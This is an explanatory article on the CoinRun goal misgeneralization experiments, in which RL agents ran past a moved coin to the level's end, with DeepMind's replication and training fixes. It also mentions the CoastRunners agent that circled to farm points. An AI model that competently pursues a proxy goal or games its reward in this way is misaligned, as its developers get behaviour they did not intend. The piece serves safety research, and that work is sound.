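# CoinRun agents that learned to run right instead of collecting the coin

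## What is CoinRun, and what does it reward?

CoinRun is a two-dimensional platform game that OpenAI released in December 2018 for training and testing AI agents. A character starts at the left end of a level, runs and jumps past hazards, and finishes by collecting a single coin at the right end. The game resembles a much simpler *Sonic the Hedgehog*. It is known in AI safety research because of a later experiment, described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on ordinary CoinRun levels and then moved the coin, and the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

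### The game as a reinforcement learning problem

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, using a number called the reward as the only feedback. OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* lays out the standard vocabulary, which fits CoinRun closely. The game is the environment, and the neural network that plays it is the agent. At each step, the agent receives an observation (a picture of the level around the character) and responds with an action (a combination of buttons). The game then advances and returns a reward, which is zero on nearly every step. An episode is one attempt at one level. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training adjusts it to increase the average total reward per episode. The agent receives no description of the task, only the pictures and an occasional positive reward.

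The agent receives a 64-by-64-pixel color image with the character always at the center. The view scrolls with the character, so on a long level the coin starts out of sight. The agent can choose from 15 button combinations, according to the documentation of the *Procgen Benchmark* code, which contains the 2019 version of the game. All the games in the collection share these combinations, and some of them aren't needed in CoinRun. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the ones that matter. Left and right change the character's horizontal speed, though less in mid-air. Up makes the character jump, and down cancels a jump or drops the character from a box. Diagonals combine two of these. The hazards are all fatal. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) lists them as stationary saws, enemies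 that pace back and forth, and chasms.

In the version that Langosco and colleagues used, touching the coin earns 10 points. Everything else earns zero, including surviving, clearing a saw, moving right, and reaching the wall next to the coin. Dying has no penalty except losing the chance to get the coin. An episode ends when the character touches the coin, dies, or runs out of time. Under the 2018 rules, the time limit is 1,000 steps, or a little over a minute at 15 steps per second, the expected pace for a human player.

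Reaching the wall does not end an episode. This is never apparent in normal play, because the character touches the coin as it gets there. In the recordings on DeepMind's page *coinrun videos*, an agent that has passed a displaced coin keeps playing until time runs out and scores zero.

Time also matters slightly because training discounts late rewards, multiplying them by 0.999 for each step of delay, so a slow agent loses some reward, though far less than one that dies. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), who introduced the game in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, report that an optimal run takes 50 to 500 steps, depending on the level. A coin worth 10 counts as about 9.5 after 50 steps and about 6.1 after 500.

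Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues trained a policy with its observations masked to find the score an agent can get without seeing the game. On CoinRun they set this minimum at 5 points out of 10, which means that a blind policy collects the coin on roughly half of all levels, and the agent needs sight for the other half. Without a picture or a memory, a blind policy can only choose its actions with the same probabilities at every moment, presumably mixing running right and jumping.

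### Actor, critic and PPO

Each agent in the moved-coin experiment used one network, in which a shared stack of convolutional layers, the standard kind for processing images, fed two outputs. The first, the actor, was the policy. It assigned a probability to each of the 15 button combinations, and the agent sampled its next action from those probabilities. The second, the critic, was a single number that estimated the discounted reward the agent would collect from the current position if it kept following that policy.

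Hilton and colleagues point out that because the coin is the only source of reward in CoinRun, the critic effectively estimates the probability of finishing the level, discounted for delay. They found errors in these estimates. In one episode, the estimate dropped from 94% to 85% for a single step because the network mistook the crouching character for a saw.

The training method is proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. It alternates between playing the game and adjusting the actor and critic. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes this loop step by step. The current actor plays a batch of steps, and the algorithm then estimates an advantage for each action, which is how much better things went after the action than the critic's estimate had implied. Suppose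 the critic estimated a 70% chance of success just before a saw, the character jumped, and the estimate from the far side is 85%. The jump gets a positive advantage, so the update makes jumping more probable when the screen looks similar. The same update also moves the critic's estimates toward the actual returns by reducing the squared error between them.

What distinguishes PPO from simpler methods is a brake on the actor's changes. Without one, Schulman and colleagues warn, maximizing the objective would lead to an excessively large update of the policy. For each action, write r for the ratio of its new probability to its old one and A for its advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

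min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" holds the ratio inside the stated range. The Procgen settings put ε at 0.2. If a good action had a probability of 30%, the update gains nothing by pushing it beyond 36% before the next batch of play. For a bad action the gain stops at 24%. The method is still a common reference point, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) takes it as the baseline to depart from.

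The critic only helps to train the actor and never chooses an action, so deleting it from a finished agent would not change how the agent plays. What the critic rates highly is therefore only indirect evidence about what the actor does, and vice versa.

### What OpenAI wanted to measure

In 2018, reinforcement learning researchers still commonly tested agents on the same levels they had trained them on. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* (2018), which announced CoinRun, compared this to testing on the training set in ordinary machine learning, which is considered an elementary mistake. An agent can do very well on ten familiar levels by memorizing which buttons to press, then fail on an eleventh. OpenAI had already tried separating training levels from test levels with *Sonic*, but it had too few levels to learn from, and progress was hard to measure.

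CoinRun removed the shortage of levels by generating them procedurally. An algorithm builds each level from a numbered seed. The same seed always produces the same level, and there are 2³² seeds. The generator first picks a random difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. An experimenter can train an agent on exactly 500 levels, or 16,000, and test it on levels it hasn't seen.

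Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues did this with training sets of different sizes, giving every agent the same 256 million steps of practice. These are their results for the better of two basic network designs, a type called IMPALA-CNN that Langosco and colleagues later used as well:

| Training levels | Training levels solved | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
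| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

An agent trained on 100 levels largely memorized them. When the training set grew to 16,000 levels, the gap between performance on training levels and on unseen ones almost closed, so the agent had probably learned to handle saws, enemies and chasms in new arrangements.

In 2019, OpenAI released *Procgen Benchmark*, a collection of 16 procedurally generated games with CoinRun as the first, because it reasoned that a single game probably does not represent all the difficulties agents face. The original 2018 version of CoinRun painted two small squares in the top left corner of each observation, one shaded according to the character's horizontal speed and the other according to its vertical speed, because a still picture does not show whether the character is rising or falling. The Procgen version leaves these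 squares out by default, which its designers say makes the game significantly harder.

Langosco and colleagues trained on the Procgen version, while Hilton and colleagues' analysis concerns the original, so findings about the inside of one network do not necessarily apply to the other. Langosco and colleagues' agents had no memory and received one image at a time, so once a coin had scrolled out of view, nothing in their input showed that it had been there.

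### The one thing that never varied

Procedural generation changed the platforms, crates, obstacles, backgrounds and artwork from level to level, but in the standard setup the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues normally trained their agents on 100,000 of these levels.

This was a choice about one game, not a limit of the method. The 2018 study also included a harder game, CoinRun-Platforms, in which several coins are scattered at random and the agent has to explore, sometimes retracing its steps. In CoinRun itself, getting the coin and reaching the end of the level were the same event. Getting the coin is the intended objective, and the agent is rewarded for it. Reaching the end of the level is a proxy, which means that it coincides with the intended objective throughout training but might not later.

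OpenAI's test could not have shown whether the agent was heading for the coin or for the right-hand wall. The new levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so the coin was in the same place. A network that headed for the coin would have earned the same score on every level as one that headed for the wall, if both were equally good at staying alive. The 98% in the table is therefore strong evidence only about the agent's skill at running and jumping.

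### Two ways to fail on a changed level

Testing whether an agent learned to collect the coin or to run right requires a distribution shift. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, use this term for test data drawn from a different distribution than the training data. A new seed from the usual generator only produces another level of the same kind, so the test has to change the kind of level, for example by putting the coin halfway along.

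An agent can fail under such a shift because its skills no longer work. On the changed level, it mistimes a jump and lands on a saw, or gets stuck against a crate, and reaches neither the coin nor the end. This is called a capability failure. An agent can also keep its skills but use them to pursue something other than what earned it reward, which Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralization. In this case, it clears the saw, dodges the enemy, passes the coin and carries on to the far wall. "Goal" here describes the agent's behavior, and whether it should also describe something inside the network is disputed.

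Both agents score zero, so the reward alone doesn't distinguish them, and an experimenter has to record where each one ended up. Because CoinRun has no negative rewards, the competent failure also does no more damage than the clumsy one. Shah and colleagues describe a case where the score does show the difference. Their agent's task was to visit colored spheres in the correct order in a simulated three-dimensional world, and it had trained alongside an expert bot that knew the order. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which usually leaves the score at 0 or 1. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skillfully and was penalized repeatedly.

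## What happened when the coin was moved?

In 2021, researchers moved the coin, hoping their agents would run past it, and the agents mostly did. AI safety researchers had predicted this kind of failure two years earlier, but the team knew of no experiment that had demonstrated it.

### The prediction

The prediction goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 essay by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors. The essay is about trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve an objective. Hubinger told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, that one of the essay's main distinctions is between the loss function, the score that training optimizes, and the objective that the model learns to follow. This distinction separates two problems. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a loss function, or in reinforcement learning a reward, that matches what people want.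 Inner alignment is the problem of getting a model to pursue what the loss function or reward describes.

CoinRun's designers wanted an agent that gets the coin and rewarded it for exactly that, so there is essentially no outer alignment problem. If the agent pursues something else, this is an inner alignment failure, at least in the broad sense many researchers use.

The essay relied on argument, and Hubinger soon began asking for experiments. Hubinger's *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (2019), a list of projects for other people to take up, includes a procedure that fits CoinRun well. The experimenter trains an agent in an environment where several simple objectives would explain the reward equally well, then tests it where those objectives lead to different behavior. The experimenter looks for a proxy that the agent pursues competently while earning little of the true reward.

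On September 23, 2019, Hubinger followed this with a fuller plan, illustrated with a maze. Suppose an agent learns to solve small mazes in which a green arrow always marks the exit, and the experimenter then puts it in a larger maze with the arrow away from the exit. The agent might get lost, find the exit as intended, or navigate skillfully to the arrow. The last outcome worried Hubinger because a capable system could then use its full abilities to pursue something nobody had asked for.

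Hubinger also saw that such a demonstration could be trivial. If a researcher deliberately builds a training environment in which two objectives always earn the same reward, nobody should be very surprised when the agent follows the wrong one. The plan was therefore to use an environment natural enough to show that the problem does not depend on a contrived setup, but simple enough that an experimenter could tell which proxy the agent had learned.

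Researchers agreed less about what kind of network the experiment needed. Hubinger thought the model had to do some sort of internal search, since otherwise it would have no objective that could fail to carry over to new situations. An ordinary network might learn to search, or it might need a search component built in. Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, had drafted a similar proposal and disagreed. Shah argued that a network could learn rules of thumb that look nothing like search but still work in new situations, and that an observer could infer an objective from the network's behavior. But Shah doubted that existing networks would learn general skills in simple environments, and wanted a more realistic environment, such as *Minecraft*, to convince machine learning researchers.

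Both expected the demonstration to require a more complex setup than it did. The CoinRun agents had no memory or built-in search, and they played a simple two-dimensional game, although they trained on a great many levels.

### Who ran the experiment

The work came out of AI Safety Camp, a program that puts people from around the world into small teams to try safety research. One of the six teams at its four-month online camp in 2021 set out to produce clear examples of the predicted failure. Its members were Jack Koch, Jacob Pfau and James Le, with Lauro Langosco as an outside collaborator. Hubinger and Shah advised the project.

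Lee Sharkey, the original paper's fifth author, came up with the CoinRun demonstration. Sharkey's team, a different one at the same camp, was trying to visualize what individual neurons in a CoinRun agent respond to, so Sharkey already had reason to know the game well.

Using CoinRun addressed much of Hubinger's worry about contrived setups. OpenAI had put the coin at the end of every level in 2018 to study something else, and the team trained its agents on the unmodified game, making new levels only for testing. The team did pick CoinRun because its coin never moves, and a skeptic could still object to that, but the game was already a widely used benchmark and its designers had not created the ambiguity to trick anyone.

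The team also avoided the argument about internal search by defining the failure in a way that applies whether or not the network does anything resembling a search. The result therefore supports the broad prediction that skills can carry over to a new situation when the objective does not. It is much weaker evidence for the essay's more specific concern about models that contain their own optimizer.

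### Training and testing

The agents were standard for their time. The team adapted a public implementation of PPO and left out the memory component of the original IMPALA network. PPO collected 256 steps from each of many parallel copies of the game and trained on each batch three times before collecting the next. A small bonus for spreading out the action probabilities discouraged the agent from settling too early on one way of playing.

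Each agent trained for 200 million timesteps on 100,000 levels, an average of 2,000 steps per level. At the pace expected of a human player, that is about five months of nonstop play. The levels used "hard" mode, one of two difficulty settings in every Procgen game. One training run took about 30 hours on a single V100, a data-center graphics processor, so a small group could run the experiment without the backing of a large laboratory.

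For the test, the team changed the game so that the coin appeared at a random place in the level. jbkjr (a forum username) and Langosco (2021) specify in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* that the coin was always accessible. This matters because missing an unreachable coin would not show what the agent was aiming for.

The test was zero-shot, meaning the agents had no practice with moved coins beforehand and their networks' weights did not change during the test. The reward could not guide an agent within an episode either, because it is not part of the network's input. An agent that runs past a coin and earns nothing will therefore not learn from this to collect the coin on later levels.

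The test also left most of the game unchanged. The character still started on the left, the level still ended in a wall on the right, and the hazards and controls were the same. There was no obvious reason for an agent that could handle saws and chasms in training to lose that ability when the coin moved, so the experiment had a good chance of separating what the agent could do from what it was heading for.

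### A test episode, step by step

Suppose a level takes 150 steps to cross and the coin sits on a ledge about halfway along. The character starts at the left, with the coin out of view. The agent plays exactly as it would on a training level, running right, jumping over a saw and waiting for an enemy to turn around.

After perhaps 50 steps, the coin scrolls into view. Taking it would be a good result by the standard of the agent's training. After the discount for delay, a coin collected after 75 steps is worth about 9.3 points, compared with about 8.6 for one collected at the far end after 150. The agent has made many jumps like the one onto the ledge, but it generally passes underneath instead. Once the coin has scrolled off the left side of the screen, an agent without memory cannot go back for it on purpose.

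The agent clears the remaining hazards and, for the first time, reaches a wall with no coin beside it, so the episode continues. The character keeps pushing right against the wall, often jumping. In a comment on jbkjr and Langosco's post, Shah summarized the behavior as "run to the rightmost end of the level and jump". If the limit is 1,000 steps, as in the 2018 rules, the character in this example spends the last 850 steps at the wall, nearly a minute at human speed, before the game ends with a score of zero.

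The character sometimes runs or jumps into the coin on its way through the level, which earns the full reward, just as if the agent had gone for the coin deliberately. A coin on the main path is easy to hit, and because the agent samples its actions from probabilities, it can hit a coin on one attempt and miss the same coin on another. An agent's average score on moved-coin levels is therefore above zero even if the coin has no influence on what it does, so measuring that influence requires an estimate of how many coins the agent would touch by accident. The team's first, simpler evidence came from the recordings, in which agents repeatedly passed coins they could easily have reached.

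The behavior was consistent across training runs with different random seeds, which change the network's starting weights and the chance events in early play. This rules out an odd habit that only one agent happened to learn. All the runs used the same network design and training method, so it is unclear whether a different design or method would have given the same result.

### How this differs from cheating and from incompetence

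People working on AI safety already had a well-known example of a game-playing agent doing the wrong thing. In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, an OpenAI agent drove in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. It earned a high score because the designers had rewarded points when they wanted a finished race, so the flaw was in the reward. jbkjr and Langosco hoped that CoinRun would become a similarly well-known example of an inner alignment failure.

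The two agents look similar in the recordings because both ignore what a person would consider the point of the game. Unlike the boat, though, the CoinRun agent scores badly on the measure it was trained on. Rewriting CoinRun's reward would not address the problem, because the reward already matches what the designers want.

When Langosco and colleagues presented the work in 2022, their slides also included a capability failure from the same game, produced by changing the contrast of the image the agent received. The change would hardly trouble a human player, who would still see a character, some saws and a coin. It interfered with the agent's skills, whereas moving the coin left them largely intact. How an agent fails evidently depends on what the experimenter changes, and the same training can leave it open to both kinds of failure.

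Researchers knew well before 2021 that neural networks learn features that predict the right answer in training but not elsewhere. The team acknowledged this and said that people who work with reinforcement learning may have known that an agent could fail in this way. Its point was that an agent relying on such a feature can still act competently, although earlier work on robustness had mostly studied cases where it did not. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* described this competent kind of failure as one that nobody had yet demonstrated in an experiment.

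The paper also reports that agents in mazes went to the corner where the cheese used to be or went by a gem's color rather than its shape. In a game suggested by Matthew Barnett, agents collected more keys than they needed to open the chests that gave the reward.

### The same test on OpenAI's agent

A team that sets out to produce a failure may end up with agents that are unusually prone to it. The CoinRun team could check for this using the agent that Hilton and colleagues analyzed in *Understanding RL Vision*, because OpenAI had published it. Its developers had trained it for other purposes, over about 2 billion timesteps, ten times as many as the team used for its own agents. It failed only about one ordinary level in 200. Like the team's agents, it had no memory.

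The team ran this agent on levels with moved coins. jbkjr and Langosco report that it behaved just like theirs, ignoring the coin and going to the end of the level unless it ran into the coin by accident. After ten times as much practice, most of it successful, it still had not learned to go after the coin. This would be expected if the coin was always at the end of the level during the extra practice.

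Hilton and colleagues had searched one of the network's layers for patterns that respond to particular objects, and they labeled one of these patterns "Coin". So the agent could apparently detect a coin, at least in its usual place, and still run past one elsewhere.

The test changed more than the coin's position. In a comment on the post, Jacob Hilton pointed out that OpenAI had trained this agent on the original CoinRun, while the team had built its moved-coin levels from the Procgen version, which does not display the character's speed in the corner of the picture. A stricter test would have moved the coin in the original game, or run the agent on Procgen levels with the coin in its normal position for comparison.

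The missing display probably does not explain the result. Losing it should mainly make the agent worse at timing jumps and landings, and the agent still reached the end. It is harder to see why that would make a coin-seeking agent stop seeking coins. But the post gives this result in a footnote without success rates, so it is more useful as a check on the main experiment than as a second measurement. Hilton, who knew the agent better than anyone on the team, wrote that there was "no doubt" that the CoinRun agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level.

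### From "objective robustness" to "goal misgeneralization"

The team posted the first version of its paper in May 2021, and Langosco and Sharkey presented it as *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* at a workshop of that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The forum post appeared on June 23, with a second post entirely about terminology. The vocabulary was already a problem. One forum reader had complained in 2019 that outsiders would take "inner alignment" for self-help, and researchers used the term in at least two ways. Some applied it to any agent that pursues the wrong objective in a new situation, and others only to models that search internally.

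"Objective robustness" came from the same forum discussions. Vladimir Mikulik, one of Hubinger's co-authors on the 2019 essay, had suggested dividing robustness into two dimensions, one for whether a system's capabilities survive a change of situation and one for whether its objective does. An agent whose capabilities survive but whose objective does not has an "objective robustness failure". The phrase is accurate but awkward, because it names a property that the agent lacks. It is also confusing, because "objective" in machine learning usually means the function that training optimizes, and in CoinRun that function was correct.

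Shah proposed "goal misgeneralization", and the paper appeared under its present title at the main ICML conference in July 2022. The new term names the failure directly and places it within generalization, a subject every machine learning researcher knows. The definition hardly changed. In the 2021 wording the agent "pursues the wrong objective", and in the abstract by Langosco and colleagues it "pursues the wrong goal". Shah's group at DeepMind was preparing a paper on the same subject and used the same term, which helped the term spread.

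James Le is not listed as an author on the published version, and David Krueger was added. The conference slides also name Laurent Orseau, who had earlier worked on a mathematical way to judge from a system's behavior whether it is better described as pursuing a goal or just reacting to what is in front of it. The 2022 paper uses this method to define goal misgeneralization formally, whereas the 2021 version relied on people's ordinary habit of explaining behavior by assuming a goal behind it. The CoinRun training recipe stayed the same, with 200 million timesteps on the hard levels.

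## How much random coin placement removes the failure, and did another team agree?

Agents trained only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end ran past it when it was moved, so two teams tried to fix this by moving some coins during training. Langosco and colleagues varied how many training levels had a moved coin, while Shah and colleagues, at DeepMind, varied how far from the end the coin could lie. Both found that a little variation greatly changed the agents' behavior.

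### Moving the coin in a few training levels

Langosco and colleagues trained several agents, varying the probability that the coin would be randomly placed in a training level. The published graph covers probabilities from 0% (ordinary training) to 20%. They then tested every agent on levels where the coin was always randomly placed. Unlike the main experiment, this one was not zero-shot, because all but the default-trained agents had already seen moved coins in training. A good result therefore means that the agents learned from rare examples, not that they could have worked out the intended objective without any.

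The team counted capability failures on training levels, where the coin was usually at the end, and cases of goal misgeneralization on the test levels.

The two rates are therefore not parts of one total. On a test level, an agent can collect the coin, reach the end without it, or fail on the way, and the graph covers only the second outcome. That rate could fall because more agents died on the way, even if no more of them collected the coin. This is unlikely to explain much of the drop, since Langosco and colleagues present goal misgeneralization as a problem that persists even when capability failures are rare.

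Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels sharply reduced goal misgeneralization, and randomizing more levels reduced it further. The paper shows these rates in a graph but doesn't give the numbers. In a comment on the forum post by jbkjr and Langosco, a reader called adamShimi estimated that 2% randomization cut the rate by about a factor of three. If that estimate is right, about a third of the failures remained.

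*CoinRun* (2023), a paper about one attempted remedy, gives a rough sense of scale. An agent trained by the same basic recipe collected the coin on 59% of 50,000 levels with moved coins and failed in some way on the other 41%. A third of that failure rate would be about 14%.

Langosco and colleagues conclude that preventing goal misgeneralization takes a different kind of diversity from what procedural generation already provided. New arrangements of saws and chasms did not prevent the failure, but moving the coin in 2,000 levels did.

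The team also estimated how often an agent would fail if it ignored the coin completely, by treating the coin as invisible and working out how often the agent would hit it anyway. Even the default-trained agents failed less often than this baseline. The coin may have attracted them slightly, or the baseline and the agents' rate may treat deaths differently. An agent that dies before the end has missed the coin but does not count as a case of goal misgeneralization. If the baseline includes every missed coin, even agents that ignored the coin completely would fail less often than the baseline.

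### Did the agents become less skillful?

adamShimi also noticed that capability failures became more frequent as random coins did, and asked the team why. The suggested answer was a threshold. With only a few moved coins, an agent might learn that it should do something more complicated than run right, without becoming good enough to do it. Nobody on the team replied in the comments, and the published paper's discussion of the graph covers only the fall in goal misgeneralization.

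The simplest explanation is that collecting coins from anywhere is a harder task. An agent that runs right has to deal with whatever is in its path. An agent that seeks coins also has to identify the coin, judge whether it is reachable, and sometimes stop or climb onto a ledge. If all the agents trained for the standard 200 million steps, those with the harder task had less time to master each part of it.

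If the reader is right about a threshold, capability failures should rise at first and then fall once moved coins are common enough for the agent to learn the new task properly. If the agents only needed more practice, longer training should reduce the failures at any given share of moved coins. An experimenter could test both explanations by training agents for 400 or 800 million steps and plotting the curve again.

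The team measured capability failures on training levels, which may also have contributed to the increase. A training set with more randomly placed coins has more of them in awkward places, such as beside a saw, where an agent might die trying to reach them. If each agent played its own mix of levels, this could explain only a limited part of the increase. At 2%, only one level in 50 is different, so the change in levels alone could add at most two percentage points, though at 20% it could add much more.

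A death and a missed coin both score zero in CoinRun, so random coin placement still helps if the agent misses far fewer coins and dies only a little more often. But if deaths rise, the fall in goal misgeneralization overstates the gain in coins collected.

### How a loss of 0.09 points can change an agent

It may seem odd that moving the coin in so few levels had much effect, because ignoring those coins costs an agent very little. Suppose a share p of training levels has a moved coin, and an agent that ignores coins still hits a moved one with probability q. Compared with an agent that always gets the coin, it loses 10 points on each moved coin it misses. Its average loss per episode is

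p × (1 − q) × 10

If p is 0.02 and q is 0.55, slightly below the 59% in *CoinRun*, the loss is 0.02 × 0.45 × 10, or 0.09 points out of 10. OpenAI's best agents in 2018 failed on about 2% of ordinary levels, a loss of about 0.2 points. Ignoring every moved coin would therefore lose an agent less than half as many points as those ordinary failures. A researcher who watched only the average reward during training would probably not notice this loss.

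But 2% of 100,000 levels is 2,000 levels, and the agent plays each of them many times. Suppose an ordinary episode takes 150 steps, while an agent that misses the coin stays at the wall until time runs out at step 1,000. Then 200 million steps would cover roughly 1.3 million episodes. About 25,000 of those would be on levels with moved coins, and an agent that kept ignoring the coin would miss it in about 11,000 of them. At 1,000 steps each, those misses would take up nearly 6% of the agent's training steps.

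Neither team measured how such episodes affect training, so the rest of this explanation is an inference from how PPO works. PPO adjusts the agent's actions one situation at a time, rather than comparing two complete strategies by their average reward.

When a coin comes into view on a ledge halfway through a level, an agent that reliably goes for it earns 10 points, and one that ignores it earns 5.5 on average. That 4.5-point difference is 50 times the average loss of 0.09, which is small only because moved coins are rare. The agent still encounters them regularly. The team's settings list four workers with 64 copies of the game each, so at 2% about five of the 256 copies would be starting on a level with a moved coin at any one time.

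The other 98% of levels do not train the agent to ignore coins again, because none of them has a coin halfway along that it could learn not to jump for. An agent could earn full reward on both kinds of level with a rule like "take the coin if it is in view, otherwise run right". If this rule had reduced its reward on ordinary levels, the agent might not have learned it from 2,000 unusual ones.

Accidental hits probably help as well. PPO can only reinforce actions that the agent tries, and an agent that hits about half of the moved coins by chance gets plenty of examples of what happens when it touches a coin in the middle of a level and what happens when it doesn't. If the moved coins were in places that the agent almost never reached, such as a high ledge off the main path, the same 2% might have much less effect.

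The same reasoning suggests why some failures remained. At 2% random placement, an agent that ignores coins still succeeds on about 99% of the training levels where it stays alive. It probably becomes good at running right early on, and after that only the rare misses train it to do anything else.

### DeepMind's replication

Shah had advised the original project, so the DeepMind team was not entirely independent of it, but its experiment was technically quite different. The team made its own changes to CoinRun, gave its agents a memory, and replaced PPO with V-MPO, a method that DeepMind researchers introduced in 2019. Like PPO, V-MPO alternates between playing the game and updating an actor and a critic. But instead of clipping the change in each action's probability, as PPO does, V-MPO selects the half of the actions in a batch with the highest advantages and makes them more likely, giving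 the most weight to the best of them. A separate limit keeps the new policy close to the old one.

The memory was a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which carries information from one step to the next. It had 256 units and sat between the convolutional layers and the two outputs. In principle, it let the agent keep track of a coin that had scrolled off the screen, or tell from successive pictures whether the character was rising or falling.

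The team trained agents on the generator's first 99,999,999 levels, about a thousand times as many as in the original experiment, and tested them on later levels. For each of 10 random seeds, the team trained an agent for up to 500,000 updates, kept the version with the best average reward, and tested it on 1,000 episodes.

| | Langosco and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | PPO | V-MPO |
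| Memory | None | LSTM |
| Training levels | 100,000 | 99,999,999 |
| What varied in training | Share of levels with a randomly placed coin | Part of the level where the coin could lie |
| What the team measured | How often agents failed in each of two ways | Average reward out of 10 |
| Main result | Random coins in 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization | Coins in the last 20% of the level were enough for coins anywhere |

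The default-trained agents failed in the same way as before. When the coin was in the middle of the level, they typically ignored it, ran to the end and scored low. The failure therefore does not depend on PPO or on the agent lacking memory, and training on a thousand times as many ordinary levels does not prevent it. The memory result is the least surprising of these, because default training never gives an agent a reason to remember a coin it has passed.

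Keeping the best version from each training run should not have biased the result if the team judged versions on levels like those in training, where both objectives earn the same reward. This selection also tends to remove unskilled agents, which makes lack of skill a less likely explanation for the low scores.

Average reward alone cannot show whether an agent ignored a coin or died before reaching it. Recordings help, but Shah and colleagues describe the ones on their companion page as cherry-picked. The team therefore tested agents with an invisible coin that they could still touch to earn the reward. An agent that relied on seeing the coin should have done worse, but the default-trained agents earned almost exactly the same reward as before.

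Their score on moved-coin levels therefore seems to have come from running into coins by chance. The test was large enough to detect a fairly weak preference. If an agent hits half the coins, its average over 1,000 episodes has a standard error of about 0.16 points out of 10. A preference that changed the outcome on one level in 20 would move the average by half a point, which should be detectable even for a single agent. Averaging over 10 agents makes the comparison more precise. The test could still have missed a weaker preference, or one that helped on some levels and hurt on others.

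### Moving the coin only a short way

DeepMind's version of CoinRun let the team set the coin's horizontal position as a percentage of the level's length. The coin dropped at that point until it landed on something solid. Each training range consisted of equally likely positions 10 percentage points apart, so in a range starting at 80%, the coin could be at 80%, 90% or 100%. The team trained agents on ranges of different widths and tested each agent on ranges of various widths.

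An agent trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level could collect coins anywhere in it. Shah and colleagues cite this as an example of "even mild diversity" in coin position producing the intended behavior, so 20% was enough but may not be the minimum. The result is stronger in one respect than the 2% result, because this agent had never seen a coin in the first four-fifths of the level, while Langosco and colleagues' agents had seen a few coins in all parts of it before the test.

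The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that DeepMind's agents needed ten times as much variation. With three equally likely positions, two-thirds of their training levels had a coin short of the end. By the same formula, again with q at 0.55, an agent that ignored those coins would lose about 3 points per episode, compared with 0.09 in the 2% case. DeepMind's agents therefore had a strong and constant reason to look for the coin, but no experience of coins far from the end. Neither team reports an experiment with coins at 80% or 90% in only 2% of levels, which would combine the two difficulties.

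The camera may explain why the agents' training generalized so far. It follows the character, so a coin near the 80% mark looks much like one near the 30% mark as long as the wall is out of view. An agent that has learned to take one should usually take the other, even if it has not learned that coins matter wherever they are.

A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained agents to find cheese that could lie anywhere within a region in the upper right corner of the maze, varying the region's size from 1 to 16, and then tested them with the cheese anywhere in the maze. The agents did better as the region grew, but to the team's surprise they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, whereas a modest range was enough in CoinRun. The agent's image shows the whole maze, so cheese in the lower left appears in a part of the image where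 the agent has never seen any.

adamShimi had suggested that a proxy might take fewer examples to correct if it is nearly as complex as the intended objective. Finding the way to a corner of a maze is much more like finding cheese than running right is like collecting a coin, so on this view the maze agents should have been easier to correct. The results seem to point the other way. They are not a fair test, however, because the maze experiment changed the range of positions and the 2% experiment changed how often the coin moved.

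### The remedy requires knowing what to vary

Both teams knew which feature to change in training because they had already decided to change it in the test. Once someone has identified the feature, the repair looks easy, since changing it in a few thousand of 100,000 training levels can prevent much of the failure. Researchers now use the term "distinguishing level" for a level where the proxy and the intended objective earn different rewards. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines how training methods perform with different shares of these levels in other games.

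Even with random coin placement, the character still starts at the left of the level, so the coin is always to its right at the beginning. An agent that learned to collect coins this way might still do badly if it started in the middle of a level with the coin behind it. Neither team changed the starting point, so their results don't show whether this would happen.

Shah and colleagues consider this the core difficulty with diverse training data, because developers would have to anticipate every relevant kind of diversity before using a system. They point out that researchers often fail to do so even in image classification, a relatively simple setting. One system for classifying skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph. Another, for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, was more likely to report the disease in images from a hospital with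 sicker patients. More photographs of the same kind would still have shown rulers more often with malignant lesions, just as more ordinary CoinRun levels still had the coin at the end.

Another DeepMind experiment shows how hard it can be to guess the relevant feature. An agent on a small grid earned a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it without a shield. Some agents trained on episodes of only 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when they could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

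More varied training solved the problem again, but this time the setting to change was episode length, which has no obvious connection to shields. The short episodes sometimes rewarded the agents for apples and never for shields, so training gave some evidence of what the reward was for, but the agents still learned to value shields too much. In CoinRun, randomly placing the coin in 2% of levels made a large difference, but that figure does not carry over to other tasks.

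Outside games, a great many things stay constant during training. Shah and colleagues' examples include the absence of a major world war and the availability of cheap, clean water in developed countries. Most such constants may be harmless. The team calls for experiments to estimate what fraction lead to goal misgeneralization when they change, and notes that many of its own examples can't be used for this estimate because the team designed them to fail.

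## What had the agent learned: to move right, to reach the wall, or something else?

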